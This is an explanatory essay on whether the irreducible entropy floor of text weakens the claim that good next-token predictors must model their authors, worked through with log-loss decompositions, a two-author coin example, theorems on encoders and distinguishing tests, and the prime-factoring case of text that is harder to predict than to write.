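# Does irreducible prediction loss undercut the claim that strong text predictors must model their authors?

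## The argument from prediction to author models, and the objection from irreducible loss

A language model is a computer program that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. Engineers train it on a very large body of writing, most of it by people. They adjust the numbers inside a neural network so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability, and repeat this over billions or trillions of tokens.

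Several researchers have argued that a program that predicts human-written text well enough must model the people who wrote it. The usual reply is that people are partly unpredictable, so no program could get every token right, and its error stops falling somewhere above zero. Training may therefore have little error left to reduce long before the program needs a model of the writer. The dispute affects how far anyone is justified in attributing beliefs, aims or reasoning to a system trained only to continue text.

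### Log loss and its floor

The standard measure of error is log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the token that came next. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The loss on a single token is zero if the predictor gave it probability 1, one bit if it gave 1/2, and about ten bits if it gave 1/1,000.

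Suppose that in some collection of letters, "tea" follows the words "I could do with a cup of" half the time, "coffee" and "cocoa" each follow a quarter of the time, and nothing earlier in the letter helps to tell which will come next. A predictor that outputs exactly those probabilities has a log loss of 1 bit when the word is "tea" and 2 bits otherwise, an average of 1.5 bits. A predictor that swaps the probabilities of tea and coffee has a loss of 2 bits for tea, 1 for coffee and 2 for cocoa, an average of 1.75. No assignment of probabilities averages less than 1.5 bits, which is the entropy of the next token given this context. The average of this entropy over all the contexts in a source of text is the entropy floor, the lowest average log loss that any predictor could reach from the context alone, whatever its computing power.

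The mistaken predictor's extra 0.25 bits is its excess loss, and this has a formula of its own. Write p(x) for the true probability of token x and q(x) for the predictor's. Then

−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)).

The left side is the log loss and the first term on the right is the entropy. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how far q departs from p. It is zero when the two match exactly and positive otherwise. For the drinks it comes to ½ × 1 − ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 0.25. Averaged over contexts, the identity reads:

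**log loss = entropy floor + excess loss**

Lowering log loss is therefore the same as lowering the average KL divergence from the true next-token probabilities, a result that also appears as a theorem in *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025). The floor depends on the text, so changing the model doesn't move it. When *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) compares two models of the same text, the floor cancels out, so the difference in log loss per token, multiplied by the length of the document, equals the difference in KL divergence. A high floor does not by itself weaken the pressure to improve, which depends on how much excess loss remains and what it would take to remove it.

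Nobody can directly measure the irreducible loss for real writing. Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, treat the entropy of language as a hard limit on how accurate any model can become, but they also stress that estimating it takes a lot of resources. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) explains that a trained model's loss gives only an upper bound on that entropy. The loss is also an average, and some tokens are much easier to predict than others. In the same paper, the small open model OLMo 2 1B became almost certain of the next token in some fraction of cases as it read more of a text. The irreducible loss can therefore be substantial even if the preceding text nearly determines many of the tokens.

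(The floor applies to fresh text. On its own training data a network can get below it by memorising. Badger and Neligeorge found that models which approached their estimated entropies without going past them did better on new text than models trained without regard to entropy.)

### Three versions of the argument

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of the argument in March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, on stage with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA. He argued that although training on the next word may look like learning statistical correlations, a network that compresses those correlations really well ends up with "some representation of the process that produced the text". Alan Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), and NVIDIA's own account, *AI Opener* (2023), both include the phrase.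 Compression is literal here, because a token with predicted probability q takes about −log₂ q bits to store, so a model with lower loss gives a shorter file. Sutskever's idea is that a model produces the shortest files by learning what generated the data.

He made the link to people explicit in an interview that year with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that predicting the next token well means that you "understand the underlying reality that led ...". He held that a network could learn from next-token prediction to deduce the thoughts, feelings and ideas that produce people's behaviour. He concluded that such a network might also extrapolate to the behaviour of a person wiser than anyone in its training data, and so exceed human performance.

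His illustration is a detective novel. On the last page the detective gathers everyone to reveal the culprit, and the next word is the culprit's name. A reader can predict it by following the clues, but not by absorbing only the style. The example is good, but whom the predictor has to model is less clear than it looks. It might model the murderer's motives or the detective's deductions, or it might just rely on the fact that novelists seldom make the obvious suspect guilty.

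Sutskever's example also suggests the objection, because understanding the novel matters a great deal for predicting the culprit's name but hardly changes the average loss. If six suspects seem equally likely, the loss on the name is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, solving the mystery perfectly would therefore improve the average log loss by only about 0.000026 bits per token.

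He could point to an experiment from before GPT-1, in which researchers at OpenAI trained a small recurrent network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A recurrent network reads text one step at a time and carries a memory forward. In his telling, once the network's predictions were good enough, one neuron tracked whether the review was favourable, although nobody had labelled the reviews. Whether the customer liked the product is a fact about the author, and it evidently helped the network predict the next character, but it is a much coarser fact than the author's hopes or motives.

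In September 2022, six months before the conversation with Huang, the pseudonymous writer janus published an essay called "Simulators". As the blog Astral Codex Ten explains it, janus concluded that a text predictor is something like a law of physics, a rule for how a text develops from one moment to the next. Earlier theorists had expected advanced AI to be an agent with a goal, a genie that carries out orders, or an oracle that answers questions, and janus thought a text predictor was none of these. The rule acts on the characters in the text, who can have goals even though the rule has none. In one case janus relayed, a user asked a model a question and got a stupid answer, then asked how a very clever AI would answer it and got a good one. On janus's account, the model was continuing a text about the question both times, and the second text had a cleverer speaker.

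Janus's claims about very capable predictors concern the limit of falling loss, and Janus conceded in the essay that loss might never reach that limit. One reason Janus gave was irreducible entropy, meaning that the available text might not contain enough information to improve some of the predictions that matter.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, defend a more moderate position. They think large language models are plausibly predictive models of the world, which have hidden states for aspects of the world and use them to predict text. They reject the idea that such a model simulates one author at a time, because what people write depends on their surroundings, so an author without an environment has no well-defined next word. But they do not expect the model to simulate everything either, because of "diminishing returns on token prediction accuracy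 with more world simulation". They expect high fidelity for the writer's immediate surroundings and low fidelity for distant things that hardly affect the text. On this view, a model simulates something when doing so improves its predictions enough, so we need to find out how large the improvement is.

### Three meanings of "modelling the author"

These versions differ in what must be true inside the network. An author variable is any fact about whoever or whatever produced a text that affects what the text says, such as identity, skill, a belief or a goal. Suppose a network is partway through an email from someone who wrongly believes that a meeting is on Tuesday.

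- **Author information** is present if some internal state of the network carries information about an author variable, for instance that the writer is a native speaker of German. This is the weakest sense.
- **An agent model** is an internal representation of the author's beliefs and goals that the network uses to make its predictions. Here the network would represent the writer as believing "Tuesday" and wanting to postpone, and would expect "Could we do Wednesday instead?" because of it.
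- **Author simulation** is an internal process that reproduces the steps of the author's own thinking: checking the diary, noticing the clash, hesitating about whom to offend. This is the strongest sense.

The sentiment neuron encodes only information about the author. Such information could be enough to satisfy Sutskever's phrase about representing the process behind the text, but not his remarks to Patel. To predict what an imaginary person with unusual insight would do, a network needs an agent model, which means it must represent something like beliefs and goals that it can recombine. The computer scientist Jacob Andreas's related thesis, that language models infer the beliefs and goals behind a text, also requires an agent model. Hubinger and colleagues' claim requires both an agent model and a model of the agent's surroundings, at least for very capable systems.

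"Simulators" is harder to classify. If it describes only how text unfolds when one samples from a model token by token, it requires no particular mechanism inside the model. Many readers have taken it to mean that the network works by running a mind, which would be author simulation. This stronger reading has drawn most of the criticism. According to a comment on the forum post *llms cannot usefully be moral patients*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the core thesis wrong, and the AI researcher Alex Turner doubted that it was useful to think of language models as simulating things.

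Sceptics argue that low loss may come mostly from computation that doesn't simulate anyone. An actress can play a convincing surgeon without simulating a surgeon's mind, by remembering her lines, watching her marks and drawing on things the character has never heard of. A network could likewise produce human text indirectly, and much of its computation may have little to do with minds. Hubinger and colleagues themselves point out that log loss rewards getting many "fiddly details" right, such as choice of synonym and formatting. They expect these details to become less important, because they are easier to learn than large-scale patterns and the gains from them run out first.

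The objection from irreducible loss seems to me strong enough to shift the burden of proof onto those who claim that predictors simulate authors. It does much less against weaker senses of author modeling. An actress playing a surgeon doesn't have a surgeon's mind inside her own, but she still needs to know what the surgeon wants in the scene, and a predictor may similarly need to represent what an author wants.

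### What a loss figure leaves open

Log loss depends only on a network's output probabilities. Two networks that give the same probabilities on every text have the same loss, even if one reasons about the writer and the other is an impossibly large table of contexts and continuations. So the training objective alone does not determine how a network makes its predictions. The blogger Scott Alexander compares this to evolution in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Natural selection shaped human brains for reproduction, yet a person doing algebra is not thinking about reproduction. He also cites work at the AI company Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts the end of a line of text. The network tracks its position along the line on helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space and compares quantities by rotating them. One could not have guessed this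 mechanism from the training objective. A network trained only to predict tokens may therefore model authors, but low loss alone does not show that it does. That conclusion needs the further premise that a network of limited size, trained in the usual way, has no easier way to reach the same loss. Sutskever tries to supply that premise by appealing to compression.

Researchers therefore have to look inside the network, most commonly with a probe. They run the network on many texts for which they know some fact, such as the writer's age, and record its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. Then they train a small model, the probe, to predict the fact from the activations, and test it on new texts. For example, Shai (2024), in *Building the science of predictive systems for AI safety*, reports that a linear readout recovers a small transformer's running estimate of the hidden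 state of its data source. The probe has to be small because a powerful one could work out the answer from traces of the words in the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, which is enough for author information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations along the direction the probe has found and check whether the predictions change to match.

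The argument concerns base models, which are trained only to predict text. Public chat systems go through further training, in which, Sutskever told Huang, developers communicate to the network what they want it to be. This second stage has different objectives, and the entropy floor of human text doesn't limit how well a model can meet them. An elaborate model of the user in a chat assistant may therefore not be evidence for the argument, because something other than prediction may have caused it.

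### The objection, step by step

Set out in full, the objection from irreducible loss runs like this:

1. Text is partly random given what came before, so log loss has a floor above zero.
2. As models grow and train for longer, their loss levels off near a floor.
3. Once loss has levelled off, the gains that remain are small.
4. Whatever an author model would contribute lies among those small remaining gains, and cheaper methods of prediction are enough for the rest.
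5. So nothing in next-token training forces a network to form an author model.

The conclusion does not follow without the fourth step, which people who raise the objection tend to leave out. An author model might have improved prediction much earlier, while loss was still falling fast. A network that infers from the first paragraph that the writer is a nurse in Leeds can use this to predict every later paragraph.

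The other premises are also less clear than they look. In the second step, "a floor" could mean the entropy floor, a practical floor, or a fitted floor. A practical floor is the lowest loss reachable with limited computation. It can be well above the entropy floor, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that some text is harder to predict than to write is about that gap. A fitted floor is the constant that researchers get by extrapolating from the losses of trained models. We can't tell which of these a loss curve is approaching just from seeing it flatten.

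The third step needs a standard for what counts as "small". The essayist Gwern Branwen has argued that the hardest abilities lie in the last fractions of a bit, and Cao and Vempala quantify a related idea. Take a test that reads the text so far plus the next k tokens and outputs yes or no. Suppose it outputs yes for a model's continuations more often than for real ones, by a margin a. Then, they prove, some adjustment to the model lowers its log loss by at least a²/(4k) nats per token. With a margin of ten percentage points and a window of ten tokens, the guaranteed reduction is 0.00025 nats per token. A reduction of that size would be invisible on a loss curve, though a ten-point margin reflects a genuine difference between real and generated text.

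From this they derive a theorem about recurrent networks. If a network minimises the loss for its size, and a slightly larger network would gain almost nothing, then no recurrent test of bounded size can tell its output from the training text by more than a chosen margin. This holds even if the loss is far from zero. One such test might check whether a writer has just contradicted an opinion stated earlier on the page, provided that a small enough network can carry it out. So the theorem counts against quickly inferring that the remaining gains are trivial because they are small. However, it assumes that training finds the minimum, the running time in its bound grows extremely fast as the window lengthens, and it covers only what a model writes, not how the model produces it.

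The eight cases that follow bear on different steps.

| Case | Step of the objection at issue |
|---|---|
| Two coin-flipping authors | Whether randomness in the text (step 1) leaves anything about the author worth learning |
| Prime factors, hashes and invented words | Whether loss levels off (step 2) because the text is random or because computation runs short |
| Shannon's guessing game and the Chinchilla fit | How high the floor is (step 1) and how much excess loss remains (step 3) |
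| Transformers trained on hidden Markov sources | Whether cheaper methods are enough (step 4), for sources whose floor is known exactly |
| Othello and chess transcripts | Whether cheaper methods are enough (step 4), for a board and for players' skill |
| Taxi routes and planetary orbits | Whether accurate prediction can come without the expected model, as step 4 supposes |
| Identifying and profiling writers | How much a text gives away about its author, and so what an author model could gain (step 4) |
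| Beliefs, goals and personas in language models | Whether the conclusion (step 5) holds for agent models as well as for author information |

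## Two coin-flipping authors: what a loss floor leaves to be learned

Suppose Anna and Ben write texts of 20 coin flips each. Anna's coin lands heads 90% of the time, and Ben's 10%. Each text is unsigned and has one author, who is equally likely to be Anna or Ben. A predictor reads the flips one by one and, before each flip, gives the probability that it will be heads. Real writing isn't this simple, but here we can calculate the entropy floor exactly and see what a predictor has to do to reach it.

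### The price of ignoring the author

Start with a predictor that gets the author's name as an extra input. For Anna it always gives heads a probability of 0.9, and its average loss is

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.469 bits per flip.

The loss is the same on Ben's texts, so it totals 9.4 bits over 20 flips. Even this predictor can't get a lower loss, because each author's flips are independent of one another.

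A predictor that does not use authorship gives heads a probability of 1/2 on every flip, because half the flips across all the texts are heads. Its loss is one bit per flip, or 20 bits per text.

A predictor that sees only the flips, but infers from them who is writing, has an average total loss of at most 10.4 bits over the 20 flips. Encoding the author's name takes one bit, and encoding the flips once the author is known takes 9.4 bits on average. Encoding the flips alone can't take more than encoding both. The exact loss is within about 0.00001 bits of this limit, because 20 flips are almost always enough to identify the author.

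The entropy floor is therefore about 10.4 bits per text, or 0.519 bits per flip, which is more than half the loss of a predictor that always answers 1/2. That predictor's loss is still 0.481 bits per flip above the floor, and the only way to reduce it is to treat the earlier flips as evidence about who is flipping.

A source with a single author whose coin lands heads 88.4% of the time also has a floor of 0.519 bits per flip, but its predictor doesn't have to infer which author is flipping. So we can't tell from the height of a floor whether a predictor needs author information to reach it.

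### One running number

The inference itself is easy. Before the first flip the odds are even. Heads is nine times as likely from Anna as from Ben, so each head multiplies the odds in her favour by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. In logarithms,

log-odds for Anna = (heads − tails) × log 9.

The order of the flips and their total number drop out of the calculation. If π is the resulting probability that Anna is the author, the next flip is heads with probability 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π).

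| Heads minus tails so far | Probability that Anna is writing | Probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.890 |
| 3 | 0.9986 | 0.8989 |

The average loss is 1 bit on the first flip, 0.68 on the second, 0.59 on the third and 0.53 on the fourth, and then it falls slowly towards 0.469. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) extends the theory to sources that mix many coins. The loss also falls along these texts as the predictor narrows down which coin it is reading, and the fall approaches a power law as the number of coins grows.

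Chedid (2026) works through almost the same example in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, with coins that land heads 80% and 20% of the time and log 4 in place of log 9. The running number is a sufficient statistic for the next flip, meaning a summary that keeps everything in the text that bears on that flip. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proves that no encoder of the text, however wide, can get a lower loss than one that holds such a summary. Trained networks can find this summary too. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained a two-layer transformer on 80% and 20% coins, and it closely followed the ideal predictor.

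*I Predict Therefore I Am* gives a related theoretical result for richer sources. Under mild conditions, the representations a model learns from next-token prediction approximate the log probabilities of the hidden concepts behind the text, given what the model has read. The log-odds for Anna is about the simplest case of this.

The probability that Anna is writing is information about the author, but it isn't a model of an agent, because it doesn't represent what Anna believes or wants. The calculation would be the same whether she was cheating at a game or had picked up a bent coin without noticing.

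There is no author simulation either, and it would be a clumsy way to predict flips. A predictor that assigned probability 1 to the result of one simulated toss would have infinite loss the first time it was wrong. To get 0.9, it would have to simulate many tosses and count the results, while a little addition gives that number directly.

A sceptic might say that even "author information" is a grand name for a tally. There is something to this. Take Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of heads as (heads + 1)/(flips + 2). It is a general-purpose rule for coins of unknown bias, with no provision for there being exactly two authors, and it does rather well:

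| Predictor | Average cost of 20 flips (bits) | Excess loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Works out which of the two authors is writing | 10.4 | 0 |
| Uses Laplace's rule | 11.4 | 1.0 |
| Remembers only the last flip | 13.9 | 3.5 |
| Always answers 1/2 | 20.0 | 9.6 |

Laplace's rule achieves about 90% of the possible reduction in loss, which supports the fourth step of the objection, that simpler methods account for most of the reduction. But Laplace's rule also carries information about the author, since anyone who has its tally of heads and tails can work out how likely it is that Anna is writing. A probe for the author would therefore succeed on a network that used the rule, even though the network would not be using the fact that there are only two kinds of author. Using that fact would achieve the remaining 10% or so of the reduction.

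Chedid distinguishes two sources of excess loss, and the table illustrates both. A predictor that remembers only the last flip discards information, and no change to how it computes its output can recover it. Laplace's rule keeps all the information but converts it into slightly wrong probabilities. A probe could detect that information is missing in the first case but would find nothing wrong in the second.

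### Authors who hardly differ

If Anna's coin now lands heads 51% of the time and Ben's 49%, a predictor that is given the author's name has a loss about 0.0003 bits per flip lower than one that always answers 1/2.

A predictor that must infer the author from the flips can't save even that much in a short text. Each head now multiplies the odds that the author is Anna by 51/49, so it takes about 55 more heads than tails to reach the 9-to-1 odds that a single flip gave before. Anna's heads outnumber her tails by an average of only 0.02 per flip, so she would need about 2,700 flips to build that lead. Over 20 flips, inferring the author saves a total of about 0.00002 bits. The saving approaches 0.0003 bits per flip only in texts of many thousands of flips.

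Finally, suppose Anna and Ben have identical coins, but Anna thinks about the sea while she flips and Ben thinks about his rent. Inferring the author then doesn't reduce prediction loss, however long the text is. Their thoughts aren't author variables in the sense used here, because they don't affect the text.

So the gain from inferring an author can be nearly half a bit per token, almost nothing, or exactly zero, depending on how differently the authors write and how much text there is to tell them apart. Real authors have traits that fall into each of these cases. For example, a writer's native language may show in the first paragraph, while a passing irritation with a colleague may never affect the text.

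### Splitting the loss in three

The same accounting works for any text. Let X be the next token, C the text so far and A the author, or any author variable. The loss is the entropy floor plus the excess loss, and the floor is H(X | C), the average uncertainty about the next token given the text. The conditional mutual information I(X; A | C) is by definition the amount by which the author's name would reduce that uncertainty:

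I(X; A | C) = H(X | C) − H(X | C, A).

Rearranging this for H(X | C) and putting the result into the formula for the loss gives

**log loss = H(X | C, A) + I(X; A | C) + excess loss**

H(X | C, A) is the randomness that would remain if every text were signed. I(X; A | C), or unresolved authorship, is ignorance about the author that the text so far cannot remove. The entropy floor is the sum of the two, so part of it is uncertainty about the author. For the original Anna and Ben, the loss per text is 9.4 bits of randomness plus 1 bit of unresolved authorship, plus the predictor's excess loss.

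The extra loss from uncertainty about the author, added up over a whole text, equals the total information that the text gives about the author, so it can't exceed the entropy of the author variable. That limit is 1 bit for two equally likely authors and about 20 bits for a million, which in a text of 1,000 tokens comes to at most 0.02 bits per token. But a predictor that fails to use the evidence about the author has extra loss on every token, so its total keeps growing with the text. In a long text from Anna, always answering 1/2 adds 53 bits of avoidable loss per hundred flips.

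(That limit is a comfort only for facts that stay fixed throughout a text, like a native language. An intention that changes from sentence to sentence is a new unknown each time, and can go on adding to the floor.)

Experiments can measure something like unresolved authorship. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), researchers trained language models on strings from artificial grammars, in some cases with labels at the front showing each string's source. Models trained with labels did no better than the others when tested without labels, but their loss was substantially lower when the labels were supplied. The labels evidently held information that the strings revealed only in part or too late. The drop in loss is what one would expect if the middle term in the formula were sizeable, though it isn't a pure measurement of that term, since the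 excess loss may also differ between the two tests.

### When the text is enough

Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, uses the same quantity to say when a text is enough for good prediction. The paper is a companion to an earlier working paper of Corielli's, *When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful?*. Let Z stand for the circumstances outside the text that bear on the next token, such as facts about the world and the speaker's beliefs, goals and institutional setting. The text is sufficient when

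I(X; Z | C) ≈ 0,

that is, when someone who has read the text would hardly change their prediction on learning the circumstances. This is unresolved authorship again, but with the author's whole situation in place of the author.

Corielli's example is a source of zeros and ones with two hidden regimes, one in which the digits strictly alternate and one in which they are fair coin flips. Suppose the digits so far have happened to alternate, and an ideal reader now puts 80% on the alternating regime. The reader should then give the alternating digit a probability of 0.8 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.9. If the digits are actually fair flips, the true uncertainty about the next one is 1 bit, but the reader's distribution has an entropy of 0.469 bits. Corielli calls the difference a sufficiency gap. Even a perfectly trained reader would be overconfident here, because its probabilities are exactly right given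 the digits so far, but those digits happen to fit the wrong regime.

The gap applies only to one unlucky case. Averaged over both regimes, weighted 80% and 20%, knowing the circumstances would reduce this reader's loss by 0.27 bits.

An outside signal about the regime can help, but Corielli shows that a signal pointing to fair flips overturns the reader's odds only when its reliability exceeds the probability the reader already gives to the alternating regime, here 80%. Only a perfect signal would close the gap completely.

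Corielli treats this mainly as a warning about trusting text predictors where the text leaves out something important. Programming is a relatively favourable case because earlier code, tests and error messages record so much of the situation. The condition is easy to misread when the question is whether a predictor models authors, because I(X; A | C) can be close to zero for opposite reasons. Near the end of a text by the original Anna, it is close to zero because the flips have identified her. The text is "enough" there because it contains so much about its author, and a predictor at the floor must have inferred who she is. For the authors who differ only in their private thoughts, it is zero because the difference has no effect on the text, so a predictor at the floor need not have inferred anything about those thoughts.

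### Which distinctions are worth keeping

If some facts about an author are worth half a bit and others a ten-thousandth, which will a predictor keep? Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proves several theorems about this in an idealised setting. A hidden state W takes one of finitely many values. For each value and each context C there is a distribution over the next token Y. An encoder turns the state into a code, possibly using the same code for several states, and a decoder predicts the next token from the code and the context. Dalla Riva's Theorem 8 gives the lowest loss that any decoder can reach with a given encoder:

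H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, code).

The mutual information here measures how much information about the next token the encoder lost by giving different states the same code. It is the average KL divergence of each state's next-token distribution from the average distribution of the states that share its code (a weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence). It is zero only if states with the same code have the same next-token distribution in practically every training context. Giving the original Anna and Ben a single code adds 0.531 bits of loss per flip. Doing so adds 0.0003 bits for the 51% and 49% coins, and nothing for the authors who differ only in their thoughts.

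Many encoders can reach the lowest possible loss, including ones that record useless detail. Dalla Riva's minimum-complexity theorem identifies the simplest of them, measuring complexity by the entropy of the code. This encoder merges exactly the states that the training text never distinguishes. Suppose the author is Anna or Ben, with their original coins, and is thinking of either the sea or the rent, with all four combinations equally likely. A code that distinguishes all four takes 2 bits. The simplest code that still reaches the lowest loss takes 1 bit and records only whose coin it is.

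Dalla Riva then adds a penalty, β, for each bit of complexity. A distinction is now worth keeping only if it reduces loss by more than β times its entropy. For two equally likely authors that entropy is 1 bit, so a penalty of 0.01 keeps the 90% and 10% authors separate and merges the 51% and 49% authors. As the penalty rises, the distinction with the smallest ratio of loss reduction to entropy is merged first. The ratios have to be recalculated after each merger because the merged group has a new average distribution.

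This is the most precise form of the objection from irreducible loss. It holds even if author information is useful, provided that the information reduces loss too little to justify the resources needed to learn it. The detective novel is a good test, because solving the mystery saved 0.000026 bits per token, less than a tenth of the saving for the 51% and 49% coins. If a network had to learn each distinction that fine separately, it would probably drop most of them. But a general ability to follow what characters know would help with every detective novel and many emails, so the resources needed to learn it would be spread across all of them. Whether a network learns to model authors through many separate distinctions or through general abilities makes a large difference to the fourth step, and Dalla Riva's theorems don't settle it.

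Entropy may be a poor measure of the capacity a network needs to tell authors apart. Suppose the original Ben wrote only 1% of the texts. Distinguishing him from Anna would then save 0.025 bits per flip, but the entropy of the distinction would also fall, to 0.081 bits. The ratio of saving to entropy would drop from 0.53 to 0.31, a modest decline for an author who has become fifty times rarer. A real network presumably needs as many weights to recognise a rare author as a common one. Rare distinctions may therefore be much more vulnerable than this ratio suggests.

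Dalla Riva says the penalised objective models a preference for simplicity, and that nobody has shown ordinary training minimises it. One check used translations of Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto*, with the language of the text as the hidden state. Dalla Riva calculated the best sequence of mergers as the penalty rose and compared it with the one-step rule. The rule matched every step for the *Commedia* and all but one for the *Manifesto*. This supports the mathematics, but not the claim that trained networks lose distinctions in this order.

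A bigger difference from language models is that the encoder in Theorem 8 receives the hidden state as input, as if it were told that the author is Anna. The context is drawn independently of the state, so it gives no evidence about it. A language model isn't given the author's name, and all its evidence about the author is in the context. The lowest loss in the theorem is therefore the 9.4 bits of a predictor that has the name, which a predictor that reads only the flips can't reach. The theorem also leaves out the computation needed to infer the state from the text. For the coins, this is a subtraction. Inferring a colleague's mistaken belief about the date of a meeting could take much more, so a distinction that would be worth keeping if the state were given might not be worth the computation needed to infer it.

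Whether a distinction is useless also depends on the corpus. Dalla Riva proves that if no possible text could separate two states, no training corpus will. If some text could separate them, a corpus without such text still leaves them merged. In one experiment, Dalla Riva trained small transformers on Lisp program code and tested whether they found properly bracketed code more predictable than code with its brackets shuffled. After training on code with all the brackets removed, the difference was practically zero (−0.002). It was 0.46 when bracketed code made up a tenth of the training mix and 0.78 when it made up the whole mix. Like the missing brackets, Anna's thoughts about the sea leave no trace in her coin flips, but they might fill her letters, and language models' training data includes people's letters and diaries.

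### From a detectable difference to a lower loss

Cao and Vempala work from the other end, starting with a visible fault in a model's writing and calculating how much loss it implies. If a test for the fault reads k tokens and has a margin of a, their bound guarantees a possible reduction in loss of a²/(4k) nats per token. For a test that detects self-contradiction within 100 tokens with a margin of ten percentage points, that is 0.01/400 = 0.000025 nats per token, or about 0.000036 bits, which is close to the reduction in loss from solving the detective story.

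In their proof, Cao and Vempala use the test to correct the model. They divide the text into blocks of k tokens. For each block that the model might write next, they multiply its probability by e^(−a) if the test outputs yes, leave it unchanged if the test outputs no, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The corrected model produces fewer of the blocks on which the test outputs yes. They prove that, for a suitable choice of where the blocks begin, this brings the model closer to real text by at least a²/4 nats of KL divergence per block, or an average of at least a²/(4k) per token.

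The entropy floor cancels out of this calculation because it is the same before and after the repair. If the source contained ten times as much pure noise, the same margin would guarantee the same reduction.

The coin example shows how conservative the guarantee is. Suppose the original Anna and Ben keep flipping well beyond 20 flips, and the predictor always answers 1/2. A test that outputs yes when 6 to 14 of 20 flips are heads would do so for about 96% of the sequences the predictor generates and about 1% of Anna and Ben's. The margin is 0.95, which guarantees a saving of 0.016 bits per flip. The available saving is 0.53 bits per flip, more than thirty times as large.

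Cao and Vempala also give a bound in the opposite direction. If a model's excess loss is e nats per token, no test over k tokens can have a margin above √(ke/2). At 0.001 nats per token, the largest possible margin over 100 tokens is 22 percentage points. At 0.01 nats it is 71 points. So an excess of only a hundredth of a nat leaves room for a test that tells the model's paragraphs from real ones most of the time, which counts further against the third step of the objection. (How much excess loss real models have is a separate matter, which depends on estimates of the floor.)

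The theorem about recurrent networks relies on the same repair. If the best network of some size failed a small test by a margin ε, a slightly larger network could contain that network, the test and the repair mechanism, and its loss would be at least ε²/(4k) lower.

The loss starts no higher than the logarithm of the number of possible tokens and can't fall below zero, so the number of sizes at which it can drop by that amount is at most 4k/ε² times that logarithm. For coin flips, with k = 100 and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 27,700 sizes. A size picked at random from a list ten times as long has at least a 90% chance of not being one of them.

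Some of these tests could well be about authors. If a small recurrent network can check whether a text keeps to one author's coin or spelling, then a network that meets the theorem's conditions will write text that passes the check to within the margin. But the tests examine only text. For 20 flips, one could replace the running number with a table that lists the right probability of heads for each of the 1,048,575 possible beginnings of a text. The table would pass every test that the running number passes. It would even carry information about the author, since a probability of 0.82 can only mean that the odds on Anna are 9 to 1. But it would contain no step that works out who is likely to be writing.

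## Prime factors, hashes and invented words: text that is harder to predict than to write

Working out whether Anna or Ben was flipping the coin took one subtraction. Inferring other facts behind a text may take more computation than any predictor has, and a predictor's loss can then level off well above the entropy floor. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used texts like these to argue against the view that a language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 can't become more intelligent than the people whose text it learns from. He replied that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it.

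| Text | What the writer does | The next token, for a reader |
|---|---|---|
| A product, then its two prime factors | Picks the primes and multiplies them | Determined, but too costly to compute |
| A hash, then the text it came from | Types the text and runs a program | Determined if the text is short, but too costly to compute |
| The results section of a paper | Copies down measurements | Hidden; partly inferable, partly random |
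| A human error | Slips | Inferable if the error is systematic, otherwise random |
| An invented word | Says whatever comes to mind | Hidden in the speaker's head; nobody knows how much of it is random |

### Products and their prime factors

Each entry in a list might give the product of two random 300-digit primes, then the smaller prime, then the larger. The author picks two primes and multiplies them, which takes a laptop very little time. A reader going from left to right sees the 600-digit product first and then has to predict the digits of the smaller prime.

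There are about 10²⁹⁷ primes of that length, so a random pair has an entropy of about 1,970 bits. The product contains all of that entropy because only one pair of primes fits it. The factors therefore add no Shannon entropy (or one bit, if the list gave them in random order). A predictor with unlimited computing power would factor the product and give every remaining digit a probability of 1.

Nobody knows how to factor such a number in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. To a predictor that can't do it, the first digits of the smaller prime look random, and each adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, to the loss. The digits stop looking random about halfway through, because half the digits of one factor are enough to compute the rest quickly, as the cryptographer Don Coppersmith showed in 1996. So the best feasible predictor loses about 500 bits on the factors in each entry, even though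 the entropy floor is zero.

Those 500 bits are the gap between the entropy floor and the practical floor. A faster factoring algorithm would lower the practical floor without changing the list. A language model may also have little computation available for each token. Cao and Vempala give the example of a prompt asking for the prime factors of 49990139543. A computer can find them by trying divisors up to about 224,000, but a model that must output the first digit immediately has only a fixed number of layers in which to find them. Yudkowsky similarly points out that someone may spend an hour polishing a rap verse that the model has to predict on the fly.

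Cao and Vempala use factoring as an example of text that is easy to write but hard to continue. A simple program can write sentences of the form "The prime factors of m are p × q" with exactly the right distribution by choosing p and q first. They assume, as cryptographers commonly do, that no efficient algorithm can factor large products of random primes more than 1% of the time. An efficient left-to-right model that wrote these sentences with the right distribution would violate this assumption, because anyone could give it the sentence up to "are" and get the factors. For large enough numbers, the output of any efficient left-to-right model is therefore at a statistical distance of at least 0.99 from the real text, on a scale where 1 means no overlap.

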